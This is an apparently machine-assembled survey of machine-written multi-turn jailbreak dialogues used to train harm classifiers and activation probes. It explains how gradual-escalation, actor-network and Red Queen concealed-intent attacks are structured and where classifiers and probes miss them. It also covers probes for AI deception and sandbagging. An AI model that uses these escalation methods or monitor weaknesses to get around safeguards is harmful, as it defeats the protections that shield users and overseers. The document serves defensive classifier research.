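# Machine-Generated Escalation Dialogues as Training Data for Harm Classifiers

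## What escalation dialogues are and why classifiers learn from machine-written ones

An escalation dialogue is a conversation with a language model in which the user's turns move from harmless or ambiguous requests towards a harmful goal. It is a form of jailbreak, an attempt to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Companies that run chatbots use harm classifiers, models that flag harmful conversations, to catch attempts that this training fails to stop. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, but real escalation dialogues are scarce, so researchers use language models to write them. A classifier trained on these dialogues may learn to recognise machine-written attacks but miss attacks that people write.

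### Harm spread over several messages

An escalation dialogue might have four user turns. The user opens with a question anyone might ask about a general topic, then narrows the topic to a part that has both legitimate and harmful uses. In the third turn, the user gives a reason for wanting more detail, and in the fourth, asks for the harmful item, identifying it only by referring to an earlier reply.

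A classifier that reads one message at a time has little evidence to use here. The first message is innocent, and ordinary users send messages like the second and third. Without the reply it refers to, the fourth may look like a request to expand on something. A classifier sensitive enough to flag any of these messages would also flag many people who mean no harm. The whole conversation is easier to judge because it shows the direction of the requests, which is also evidence.

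Some widely used safety classifiers still score messages one at a time, including the original release of Llama Guard 3, which is openly available. *TRACE* (2026) adapts Llama Guard 3 to dialogue by supplying the full conversation and an instruction to consider where the requests are heading. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) suggests what message-by-message reading misses. It tests small classifiers on 500 five-turn dialogues built from a template, whose last turn repeats a known malicious request word for word. One of them, a support vector machine that relies heavily on vocabulary, caught 96% of the conversations only at the last turn, missing the earlier escalation.

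Escalation also changes how the chatbot behaves. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares the same harmful objective posed as a single query and spread over a simulated conversation. All three assistant models tested produced much more harmful output in the conversation. The model's own refusals may therefore be weakest in the dialogues that a single-message classifier handles badly.

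*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) measured how well a single direction in a model's internal activations separates attacks from harmless dialogues. In three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the separation was best when the model had processed the full conversation, and generally fell when the researchers removed the history or pasted the whole exchange into one message.

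More context does not help every detector, though. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) adapted a detector designed for single prompts and found that it worked best on human-written attacks when it scored one user turn at a time. They attributed this to harmless turns diluting the signal. Giving an old detector longer text apparently does not replace training one on dialogues.

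### The attacker, the target and the judge

Up to three models produce a machine-written dialogue. The attacker model writes the user's turns, and the target model answers them. A judge model then scores or labels a reply or the whole dialogue. Pipelines that build dialogues in the same way form a generator family. Examples include gradual escalation and scenarios in which the user conceals their real intent.

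Sheta and colleagues used all three roles to build their test data. They gave a 70-billion-parameter attacker model 200 objectives from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours, and had it converse with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A judge rated each reply on a scale, and the researchers converted each rating to a yes or no using a cut-off of 0.9. This produced 149 confirmed attacks, with a median of three user turns. The other 51 runs failed because the attacker's prompt exceeded the system's limit of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words).

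A classifier of whole conversations usually learns from conversation-level labels, one per dialogue rather than one per turn. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) represents a conversation as a sequence of turns C with a label y, where y = 1 marks a jailbreak and y = 0 a safe conversation. Datasets differ on whether an unsuccessful attempt is labeled 1.

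### Text classifiers and activation probes

Harm classifiers come in two kinds. The first, the text classifier, reads the words of the conversation and is often a language model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains such classifiers on synthetic data. Staff write a "constitution" that sets out categories of content. A model trained only to be helpful generates queries across those categories, with harmful and harmless replies to each, and the developers then fine-tune the classifier on this data.

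In the original design, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that assesses each reply in the context of the full conversation. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 queries and 2 in the newer one over 226,000. The lower rate is consistent with context mattering, though the counts are small and the two systems protected different models.

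The other kind, an activation probe, does not read text directly. While a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors while the language model's own weights stay fixed. In the simplest version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the score is an average over the n tokens of the input:

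score = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) + b

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. A sigmoid function converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. A probe costs little to run because the monitored model has already computed the activations that the probe needs. Checking every exchange with a second language model of comparable capability could double the cost.

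In long conversations, a few harmful tokens among thousands hardly change the average score. Kramár and colleagues had better results on long inputs with probes that use the highest-scoring token instead, but they do not claim to have solved the problem of multi-turn data. Cunningham and colleagues faced a related difficulty because their labels cover a whole exchange while their probe makes a prediction at every token. Their training method lets the probe rate an opening as harmless even when the exchange later turns harmful, which is the correct rating for the first turns of an escalation dialogue.

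A text classifier can learn from any complete transcript, but a probe learns from the activations of one particular model, so it matters who wrote the assistant's replies. Replies written by that model are called on-policy, and replies from any other source are called off-policy.

### The human data

The main public set of human-written attacks is Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which Li, Han and colleagues (2024) released with *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. It contains 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, a little over five per conversation. Scale AI used experienced red-teamers, who had at most 30 minutes for each HarmBench behaviour. If the first red-teamer succeeded only partly, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked apparent successes and could send a behaviour to a third red-teamer, and GPT-4o made the final check. A smaller experiment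 on biosecurity questions had no such time limit.

This care produced reliable attacks, but their range is limited. All the red-teamers were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and the defences they attacked on HarmBench all protected the same model, Llama 3 8B. Each conversation carries one of seven tactic labels. Only one of these describes a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request, while others, such as asking directly, need no escalation. The set contains only successful attacks. Before release, Li and colleagues removed many behaviours related to biological, chemical and cyber security, areas that a harm classifier most needs to cover. They also removed every assistant reply, so anyone who wants complete dialogues has to generate the replies. Li and colleagues restrict the data to research use under a non-commercial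 licence, and researchers must apply for access.

*WildChat*, by contrast, is very large, but almost none of it consists of escalation. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to ChatGPT through a public website to people who agreed to have their chats published. The public release contains 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages, collected from about 205,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. Roughly 41% have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten.

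OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of the user turns, but 88.51% of those were sexual content, so only about 0.7% of all user turns were flagged for anything else. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues examined were prompts that circulate online, which users had pasted in. The seven most prominent appear 9,845 times in total. A pasted prompt puts the whole attack into one message rather than building up to it over several turns, as an escalation dialogue does.

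Other counts also find that little of the text in real chatbot conversations is jailbreak-like or toxic. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) applies a word list to 1.5 million user turns and marks 0.43% of them as jailbreak-like, but the 6,403 flagged turns contain only 2,199 distinct texts. In *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of real chatbot conversations, the moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages, less than half the WildChat rate. WildChat's rate may be unusually high, because the service required no account and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted more toxic use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cautions that WildChat is not a representative sample of ChatGPT users, but calls it probably the best public dataset of its kind. A larger release of 3.20 million conversations does not help much with attacks either, because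 its publishers first removed 1.54 million toxic ones, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

Searching such logs for escalation is also circular. Moderation tools that score single turns tend to miss conversations in which no single turn is alarming, and finding those conversations reliably would require the classifier that the data is meant to train.

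### The case for generated dialogues

Pooling existing sources yields little training data. *Defensive M2S* (2026) combines two sources of multi-turn attacks with harmless conversations, keeps conversations with at least eight user turns and balances the two classes, which leaves 385 unsafe and 394 safe conversations for training. The training set of Hu and colleagues has 48,339 jailbreak conversations, ninety times as many as MHJ. Successful HarmBench attacks took the MHJ red-teamers between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. At 12.6 minutes each, people would need about 10,000 hours to write as many jailbreak conversations as Hu and colleagues have, not counting failed attempts or review. Li and colleagues themselves put the cost of human red-teaming orders of magnitude above that of automated attacks.

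Generating dialogues gives researchers more data and more control over what it contains. Hu and colleagues observe that existing attack collections concentrate on particular tactics, and that one consists entirely of five-turn conversations. With generated dialogues, they could vary the length and the speed of escalation, and add types of attack that the collections rarely contain. They could also produce hard negatives, which are harmless dialogues that resemble attacks in topic, length or structure, such as one in which a student's questions become steadily more specific. Ordinary chat logs contain few hard negatives, and without them a classifier may learn to treat any long, increasingly detailed conversation as an attack.

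### Measuring a classifier

A classifier scores each conversation, and its operator picks a threshold. Conversations that score at or above the threshold count as harmful. Suppose four attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless dialogues score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier catches three of the four attacks, a recall of 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless dialogues, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 50%.

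AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless dialogues, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless dialogue. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an attack and a harmless dialogue, and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the two groups perfectly.

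A classifier with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber attacks in real traffic. At a false-positive rate of 20%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would raise 200,000 false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their conversation-level classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day at the same volume.

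### From machine-written attacks to human ones

All these measures depend on the dialogues in the test. One of the classifiers in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* flagged all 500 templated dialogues, typically by the second turn, and the paper attributes part of that result to the fixed template. The template's wording is a stylistic artifact, a feature of wording, length or structure that comes from how a dialogue was produced and not from its harm. An artifact that a classifier uses to predict the label is called a shortcut. Harmless dialogues can mislead in the same way. Sheta and colleagues chose a threshold using machine-written harmless dialogues, and it flagged most of the real conversations in their WildChat sample.

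More data from the same generator does not solve this problem. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes on synthetic conversations to read attributes of the user, a different task with the same problem. Performance on held-back synthetic conversations levelled off at roughly 300 to 500 training conversations per category. The "control" probes, one of two kinds in the paper, failed to generalise to comments that people had written on Reddit, because the synthetic conversations did not cover responding to requests of that type.

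Anyone building or assessing these systems needs to know when a classifier trained on machine-written attacks recognises human ones. A held-out-generator test, which uses dialogues from a generator or dataset that supplied no training data, gives a first indication. Human attacks are a harder test, and a set of 537 conversations is far more useful for this testing than for training.

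## Attacker models that converse with a live target

Sheta and colleagues produced their attacks in a closed loop, in which the attacker model reads each of the target's replies before it writes the next turn. A single model that writes a whole dialogue at once has to invent the assistant's replies along with the user's requests. In a closed loop, the replies come from a real chatbot, and the judge's score is some evidence that the attack worked. But the rules for stopping, retrying and discarding runs also shape the data, and a classifier can learn the patterns they leave.

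The gradual-escalation family of generators goes back to Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*.

### The loop as a sampling process

A run starts with a harmful goal g, usually from a public benchmark, and a tactic z, the general approach that the attacker takes. Let uₜ be the user's turn number t, aₜ the reply to it, and hₜ the conversation up to and including that reply. Each round has four steps:

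1. The attacker model draws a turn uₜ from A(u | g, z, hₜ₋₁).
2. The target model draws a reply aₜ from M(a | hₜ₋₁, uₜ).
3. The judge model computes a score sₜ = J(g, hₜ).
4. The run ends if sₜ reaches a cut-off c or if t has reached the turn limit T. Otherwise the next round begins.

The target sees the conversation, but only the attacker and the judge receive the goal. Because language models sample their text, the same goal and tactic produce a different dialogue each time. Husieva and Alvarez used this variation by running three generators, including Crescendo, against three open models, with 20 attempts per goal and at most ten turns per attempt. For the 100 harmful goals in their training data, each generator-target pair had 2,000 runs.

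After the last round comes the filter. Many pipelines keep only the successful runs, so if the loop produces a dialogue d with probability p(d), the finished dataset follows a different distribution:

p_kept(d) = p(d) · k(d) / P(success)

Here k(d) is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. The builder chooses the goals, tactics and models. The target and the judge then determine, through k, which dialogues are kept, so any mistakes the judge makes directly affect the data.

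The score cut-off also affects which runs count as successful. Sheta and colleagues required a score of 0.9, whereas Husieva and Alvarez required the final reply to score at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply that both judges scored 0.7 would be a failure in one dataset and a success in the other. The turn limit also affects the label, since a run stopped at turn ten might have succeeded at turn twelve. A "failed" label therefore means only that the run did not succeed within the limit, not that the conversation was harmless.

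### SaFeR-Steer, a loop built for safety training

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a closed loop to build training data for chatbots that read images as well as text. They wanted a safer chatbot rather than a classifier, but they describe their filtering in unusual detail. They began with single questions about images, taken mostly from existing datasets, and expanded them into three separate groups of multi-turn dialogues: harmless dialogues, dialogues with a disguised risk, and what they call strong red-team dialogues. They applied a success filter only to the strong red-team group.

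For that group, a generator model first describes the image and rewrites the goal according to a tactic. A planner then scripts the user's side of a conversation of 1 to 10 turns. The pipeline plays the script against one fixed target, and a judge rates the replies on a five-point scale. An outright refusal scores 1, a refusal that offers a safe alternative 2, a vague answer without usable steps 3, a partial leak of harmful information 4, and full compliance 5. The pipeline stops a run as soon as a reply scores high enough, and keeps only dialogues that score 4 or more. The resulting seed pool contains only the user's turns.

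The planner writes its script before the target replies, so the course of the conversation depends on predicted replies. Crescendo's attacker, by contrast, can change direction after every reply. Hu, Li and colleagues add this flexibility in a second stage, where GPT-4o mini rewrites each scripted turn to fit the conversation so far, Gemini 3 Pro answers under safety guidelines, and GPT-5.2 scores the result.

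At this stage the filter is reversed, and it keeps a dialogue only if its least safe reply passes a safety threshold and its replies are helpful enough on average. The resulting fine-tuning set has 12,934 dialogues with an average of 6.23 turns, and nearly half have seven or more.

Some dialogues in this set therefore combine user turns selected because they succeeded against a target model with replies selected because they were safe. These dialogues are safe if the label describes what the assistant produced, but many of them are attacks if it describes what the user was trying to get. Anyone who reuses data from a pipeline like this one needs to know which filter ran last.

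Hu, Li and colleagues also asked three annotators whether sampled dialogues looked like plausible real conversations, and they report 91% agreement on 500 dialogues from the fine-tuning set. That figure counts every dialogue on which all three annotators gave the same answer, including any that all three found implausible, so it measures how consistent the annotators were, not how realistic the dialogues are.

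### How keeping successes skews the mix

Suppose a builder tries two tactics 100 times each and keeps only the dialogues in which the target gives in. If the first tactic succeeds 80 times and the second 20 times, the dataset will contain four times as many dialogues using the first tactic as the second. In general, a tactic's share of the dataset is proportional to q(z) · r(z), where q(z) is how often the builder tries tactic z and r(z) is the fraction of those attempts that succeed. A tactic that never works on the target will be missing from the dataset, even if real users try it often.

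Attack goals will also be unevenly represented, because topics that the target readily refuses will supply few dialogues. These may well be the topics that its developers considered most dangerous. The classifier would then have the fewest training examples on the topics where a missed detection would do the most harm.

Retrying each goal until one attempt succeeds reduces the dataset's bias toward easier goals, but not its bias toward easier tactics. If one goal has a 20% chance of success per attempt and another has a 1% chance, the easier goal is 20 times as likely to enter the dataset after one attempt each. With up to 20 attempts each, the chances are 99% and 18%, a ratio of about 5 to 1. But if one tactic succeeds four times as often as another and the builder picks between them at random for every attempt, the first success still comes from the easier tactic four times out of five.

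A builder who records every attempt can undo part of the skew by giving each kept dialogue a weight of 1/r(z). The weight is 1.25 for the first tactic and 5 for the second, so both count for 100 again. Weighting adds no new examples, however, so anything peculiar about the second tactic's twenty dialogues counts five times as much.

A cruder method is to limit the size of each group. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) does this in a dataset for detecting when models state falsehoods, capping each of its 28 families at 8,000 transcripts. A cap keeps an easy tactic from dominating the dataset, but it cannot add a tactic that the target always resisted.

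The remaining option is to keep the failed attempts, as Husieva and Alvarez did. Whether they should be labeled positive depends on what the classifier is used for. A system that blocks harmful replies has little to block when the target has refused. An operator looking for accounts that repeatedly try to misuse a service would want to catch failed attempts as well.

An attack's success is a poor proxy for harm. Husieva and Alvarez computed one direction that separates attacks from harmless dialogues and another that separates successful attacks from failed ones, and the two were only weakly similar. A probe that learned to tell successful attacks from failed ones would therefore measure something other than harmful intent, though their analysis is correlational.

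A classifier that misses failed attacks can still do well when tested on human data such as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, which also contains only successful attacks.

### Missing refusals and uniform endings

Husieva and Alvarez describe how Crescendo removes a refused turn from the target's active context. The attacker then tries again from the point before that turn. If the attacker writes eight turns, the target refuses three, and the builder saves only the active context, the transcript has five turns in which the assistant always helps and the user never has to rephrase anything.

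Human attempts contain refusals, after which people argue, reword the request or come back to it later. This persistence is valuable evidence for a classifier, but the classifier cannot learn to use it if the harmful dialogues in its training data contain no refusals. If the harmless dialogues come from ordinary chats, in which assistants do sometimes refuse, the classifier may even learn to treat a refusal as a sign that the conversation is harmless.

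A transcript without refusals can be realistic, since some chat interfaces let people edit an earlier message and continue from there. The problem is a training set in which every attack looks like that. Saving the full log, with the discarded turns in their original order, takes almost no extra effort and lets the builder include both versions.

When an attacker stops at its first success, every attack ends with its most harmful reply. Other conversations can continue past that point. Hu, Li and colleagues ran an open model with 3 billion parameters on their benchmark before giving it any additional safety training. It produced at least one unsafe reply in 82% of the dialogues, but its final reply was unsafe in only 56%. This suggests that in about a quarter of the dialogues the harm came earlier and the conversation then moved on. Early stopping never produces such dialogues, so a classifier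 trained on its output could do well by using only the last exchange. Early stopping also ties a conversation's length to the difficulty of its goal, because the attacker reaches easy goals in fewer turns.

### Dialogues fitted to one target

An attacker in a closed loop finds whatever works on its target, and that can vary a great deal even between related models. Hu, Li and colleagues found that, on the same benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version of the model they tested gave an unsafe reply in 68% of dialogues, compared with 82% for the smaller version. After their safety training, the smaller version's rate fell to 32%. A filter that kept only successful attacks would have selected different dialogues in each case.

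The target probably also affects the pace of escalation. An attacker has little need to escalate slowly against a weakly defended model. The attacks that Sheta and colleagues collected from their small target are typically shorter than the human ones in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. The goals, defences and attackers differed too, so the target cannot explain the whole difference. Still, a builder whose loop produces mostly three-turn attacks should not expect the classifier to have learned to recognize slow escalation.

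Targets also change over time, and attacks suited to last year's model may not resemble those that people use on its successor. In the final stage of *SaFeR-Steer*, a model writes new follow-up attacks in response to the chatbot's latest answers while the chatbot is still being trained. When Hu, Li and colleagues removed this feature, the share of dialogues that met their safety standard fell from 55.5% to 51.1%. The effect is modest, and because the experiment trained a chatbot, it does not show whether classifiers would gain as much from fresh attacks.

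The obvious precaution is to run the loop against several targets. Husieva and Alvarez used three models from different developers with different safety training, so a conversation that works on one does not automatically work on the others. This variety also prevents a text classifier from relying on the assistant's writing style to identify attacks. If one model wrote all the replies in the attacks and another wrote all the replies in the harmless dialogues, a classifier could separate the two groups by style alone.

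### Whose replies an activation probe learns from

A deployed activation probe is mostly applied to replies that the monitored model generates itself (on-policy replies). If the training dialogues come from an attacker conversing with a different target, the probe is trained on the monitored model's activations as it processes another model's text, which may differ from its activations when it generates its own.

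Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, give reasons to expect such a difference. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its prediction over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then processed all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those of about 70 billion.

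Asvin G. and Lindsey gave a single model multi-turn conversations in a fixed format and varied only whether the assistant's turns were the model's own replies or came from a small model of another family. The activation patterns that track surprise and uncertainty lay in nearly unrelated directions in the two cases, so a probe that relied on them would transfer badly from one kind of dialogue to the other. But the study did not test harm probes, and the patterns that represent harm could be more stable. The researchers also note that some experiments used only one model and that the prompts were simple.

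Kirch and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences for probes directly in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. For each of eight behaviours, including deception and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), they trained probes on replies produced in different ways and compared how well the probes generalised. They used several language models and tested both linear probes and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token.

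How the replies were generated could change a probe's performance considerably, but the size of the effect depended on the behaviour. Kirch and colleagues also found a way to predict how well off-policy probes will generalise when on-policy examples are unavailable. A probe's success on data in which the model had an incentive to show the behaviour predicted its success on on-policy data. From this test, they expect that deception and sandbagging probes trained on off-policy data may fail in real monitoring.

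Changing the subject matter of the training data hurt performance more than changing which model wrote the replies, so Kirch and colleagues recommend off-policy data from the right domain over on-policy data from the wrong one. For someone building an escalation dataset, this suggests that harmful conversations with another model's replies are a better starting point than the monitored model's own replies in an unrelated task.

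*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a smaller result in the same direction from a related method, which trains language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with the monitored model's own output raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three training runs. Switching to conversational data produced a larger gain.

How the builder obtains the behaviour may matter more than who wrote the words. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates lies a model told under instruction from lies it told unprompted. On a paired version of AUROC, its detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on the instructed lies. On the unprompted lies, the on-policy detector scored 0.61 and the off-policy detector 0.54 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.72 and 0.53 for one with 70 billion. On-policy data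 helped, but the scores stayed well below those for instructed lies. The paper adds that the unprompted lies were subtle, which may account for some of the misses.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfect on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed examples to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart did no better than chance on spontaneous ones. Detecting deception is a different task from detecting harm, so the parallel is tentative. Still, the result is a reason for caution about filling in missing assistant turns by instructing a model to write harmful replies. In a live loop, as in deployment, the target produces such a reply because the conversation led it there.

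Not all the evidence favours on-policy data. The dataset of Hollinsworth and colleagues has 163,016 transcripts, and most of the models they monitored wrote none of them. Their best probes still reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting when an AI agent was secretly working on a task the user had not asked for, in transcripts the agent itself had produced. The strongest text-based monitor that saw the same actions reached 0.977. Broad training data can apparently make up for much of the lack of on-policy data.

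Hollinsworth and colleagues' method may also have avoided part of the problem. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question about whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, followed by a ready-made "yes" or "no". The probe read the activations on that inserted exchange, so in both training and testing it was applied to text the agent had not written. A probe that reads a chatbot's replies directly lacks this protection.

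The simplest way to get on-policy replies is to use the monitored model itself as the target. The attacks will then be fitted to that model, and if it is well defended, few of them will succeed. Using a weaker target yields more dialogues but makes the replies off-policy. A compromise is to take the user turns from a run against the weaker target and have the monitored model answer them. Some conversations will then stop making sense because a later user turn refers to something the new replies do not contain, and the monitored model may refuse where the original target complied. The old success labels therefore no longer apply, and a judge has to score the new dialogues.

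Mixing sources is safe only if the mixture is the same for attacks and harmless dialogues. If the attacks contain another model's replies while the harmless dialogues contain the monitored model's own, a probe can score well by detecting which model wrote the replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this by adding off-policy transcripts to the families that contained on-policy ones.

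## Actor networks and concealed-intent scenarios

Unlike the closed loop, two other generator families have the builder plan the conversation before it starts. The actor-network family uses a separate plan for every goal. The concealed-intent family, best known from the Red Queen dataset, uses a few dozen scripted conversations and inserts a different harmful action each time. Reusing scripts makes Red Queen more than thirty times as large as the main actor-network dataset, but its dialogues closely resemble one another. A classifier can therefore do well on Red Queen test data simply by recognising the scripts, unless the builder splits the data carefully.

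### Routes through an actor network

In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) start from the sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, which treats objects as actors alongside people. For each harmful goal, a language model generates a network of related people, books, media and social movements under six headings: creation, execution, distribution, reception, facilitation and regulation. For a harmless topic such as vaccination, the scientist who developed a vaccine would come under creation and the agency that licenses it under regulation.

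Each conversation opens on an actor linked to the goal and moves towards the goal, so two dialogues with the same goal can begin on different subjects and take different routes. By default, Ren and colleagues used three actors per goal and allowed at most five user turns.

GPT-4o wrote the user's turns and provisional assistant replies, which were its predictions of what a target would answer, so a complete dialogue existed before any target had taken part. An optional later step adjusts the user's turns to a real target's replies. Anyone who reuses dialogues of this type should check whether the builder saved them before or after a target answered, because the earlier versions contain only GPT-4o's guesses at the assistant's replies.

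Ren and colleagues measured variety by running each generator three times per goal and comparing the user turns using sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers. Higher scores mean more variety. The actor-network turns scored between 0.32 and 0.36, depending on the target, and the turns from Crescendo, the gradual-escalation generator, scored between 0.22 and 0.25. The researchers call the measure a distance in one place and a similarity in another, so the ranking is more informative than the values.

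Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rated the user turns much less likely to be unsafe than the plain harmful requests. Reading the whole conversation should therefore help a classifier most on these dialogues, and a builder cannot rely on a message-level classifier to label them.

All the networks are in English. Ren and colleagues point out that the actors connected with a goal differ between languages and cultures, so translated dialogues would not train a classifier on the routes that speakers of other languages might take.

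### What SafeMTData contains

Ren and colleagues used their generator to build a safety dataset, released as SafeMTData. They started with the training data of Circuit Breaker, a defence that works on a model's internal representations, filtered out overlap with the HarmBench benchmark, and sampled 600 harmful instructions from the rest. They turned these into 1,680 multi-turn dialogues.

The builders create the safe replies by using a judge model to find the target's first harmful reply and inserting a refusal at that point. The assistant then cooperates while the requests are acceptable and refuses once they are not, which is what a chatbot should learn to do. For a classifier, the edit creates the same labelling problem as the *SaFeR-Steer* fine-tuning set, which also combines attacks with safe replies.

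To get harmful replies as well, *X-Boundary* (2025), a paper on defending chatbots, sent the SafeMTData user turns to DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model and used HarmBench's classifier to select the harmful answers. A classifier that judges outcomes could learn a lot from pairing these answers with the refusals, since the user turns are the same in both versions. But the refusals come from a different source and are usually much shorter, so the classifier might learn to tell the two apart by style and length.

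In the benchmark for their detector, Hu and colleagues label 192 SafeMTData dialogues as safe, describing them as conversations that touch on sensitive topics with genuinely benign intent. This is hard to reconcile with *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* and *X-Boundary*, which describe the user turns as attacks, unless Hu and colleagues selected harmless dialogues by some other means.

The labelling rule counts an attack as safe if no assistant turn contains harmful content. But the detector scores each conversation without its final assistant turn. If a dialogue ends with the inserted refusal, the detector's input includes the attack but not the reply that made it safe, and any alarm counts as a false positive. The effect on the overall results is small because the 192 dialogues make up only 2.3% of the benchmark's safe conversations. In a training set with a larger share of SafeMTData,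 the same choice would teach the classifier to ignore real attacks.

The size of the release also needs checking, because Hugging Face's *SafeMTData* page, last updated in November 2024, lists about 2,280 rows, 600 more than the number of dialogues in the safety dataset. The extra rows may be the attacks that Ren and colleagues used for evaluation, since three routes for each of 200 HarmBench goals would come to exactly 600. This is only an inference from the numbers. If it is right, a builder who trained on all the rows and tested on MHJ, whose human-written attacks also pursue HarmBench goals, might be testing the classifier on goals it had already seen.

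Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on the multi-turn data reduced the success rate of actor-network attacks on HarmBench goals from 78% to 32%. Circuit Breaker reduced it to 28% with single-turn data and to 16.5% with the multi-turn data, so the dialogues seem to contain something that single harmful requests do not. The test used new goals but the same generator, so it provides little evidence about attacks from other sources. Ren and colleagues also report that the safer models were less helpful.

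### Red Queen's forty scenarios

In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of scenarios in which the user claims that someone else is planning a harmful act and asks for harmful material under the pretence of trying to stop it. In half of the scenarios, the user meets the supposed wrongdoer through an occupation, such as police officer, teacher or priest, and in the other half the wrongdoer is someone the user knows personally, such as a friend, neighbour or son.

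The scenarios cover five occupations and five relationships. Each of these ten seems to come in four versions, with one, three, four or five user turns, which gives the 40 scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B generated them from a general template. The longer versions add details or break a request into smaller steps, and the single-turn version merges all the user's turns into one message.

The harmful actions come from BeaverTails, a public dataset that includes malicious questions in 14 categories. Jiang and colleagues grouped the questions by meaning and picked 100 representative ones from each category. GPT-4o then reduced each question to a short description of an action, and the researchers checked all 1,400 by hand. Combining each of the 1,400 actions with each of the 40 scenarios gives 56,000 items.

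If the count of 40 does include the single-turn versions, then 14,000 of these items are single messages and only 42,000 are conversations. Even the conversations fit the idea of escalation only loosely, because the user names the harmful action in the first turn, attributes it to somebody else, and conceals only their own intention. Actor-network dialogues begin with subjects only distantly related to the harmful one. A classifier trained only on Red Queen could therefore learn to rely on the opening message, which would give it little evidence of harm in an actor-network dialogue.

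### Fixed replies and one real answer

Almost everything the assistant says in Red Queen is fixed text. The scenarios printed in the paper script both sides of the conversation, with a single gap in the user's first turn for the action, so the assistant's earlier replies are the same whatever the action is. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues gave the tested model the script through the last user turn and judged only the reply that followed, which was the only assistant turn the model wrote.

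This leaves very little variety in the assistant's replies. Scripts of three, four and five turns contain two, three and four ready-made replies respectively. Ten occupations and relationships at these three lengths therefore need at most 10 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 90 different replies for all 42,000 conversations, and each reply appears in at least 1,400 of them. Some fixed replies also read oddly, because the same general answer about gathering evidence has to follow both a violent crime and rude behaviour.

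Such data creates two problems for an activation probe. The scripted replies are off-policy for the monitored model, except perhaps when that model is Llama 3.1 70B itself. The action is also only a few words in a conversation of several hundred, so it hardly affects an average over all tokens.

The final reply needs its own label, and Jiang and colleagues found that existing judging methods labelled replies poorly. On 100 sampled replies that three people had labelled, four existing methods missed between 39% and 100% of the harmful ones. Models often added a warning to a harmful plan, such as a note that it was fictional, which misled the judges. A new judging prompt, used with Llama 3 70B, agreed with the human labels 96% of the time. Its advantage was smaller on 300 examples from another benchmark, where it reached 87% and two of the older methods reached about 85%.

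### The defence trained on Red Queen

Jiang and colleagues also used the dataset to make chatbots safer. They took 20 dialogues in which the target had given in from each combination of scenario and category, or 20 × 40 × 14 = 11,200 in total. Each dialogue has two endings: the harmful plan that Llama 3.1 70B had produced, and a refusal with an explanation from the 405-billion-parameter version. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same conversation.

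The researchers tested the result on 5,539 other Red Queen dialogues. They checked for side effects with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in 14 fields, and AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

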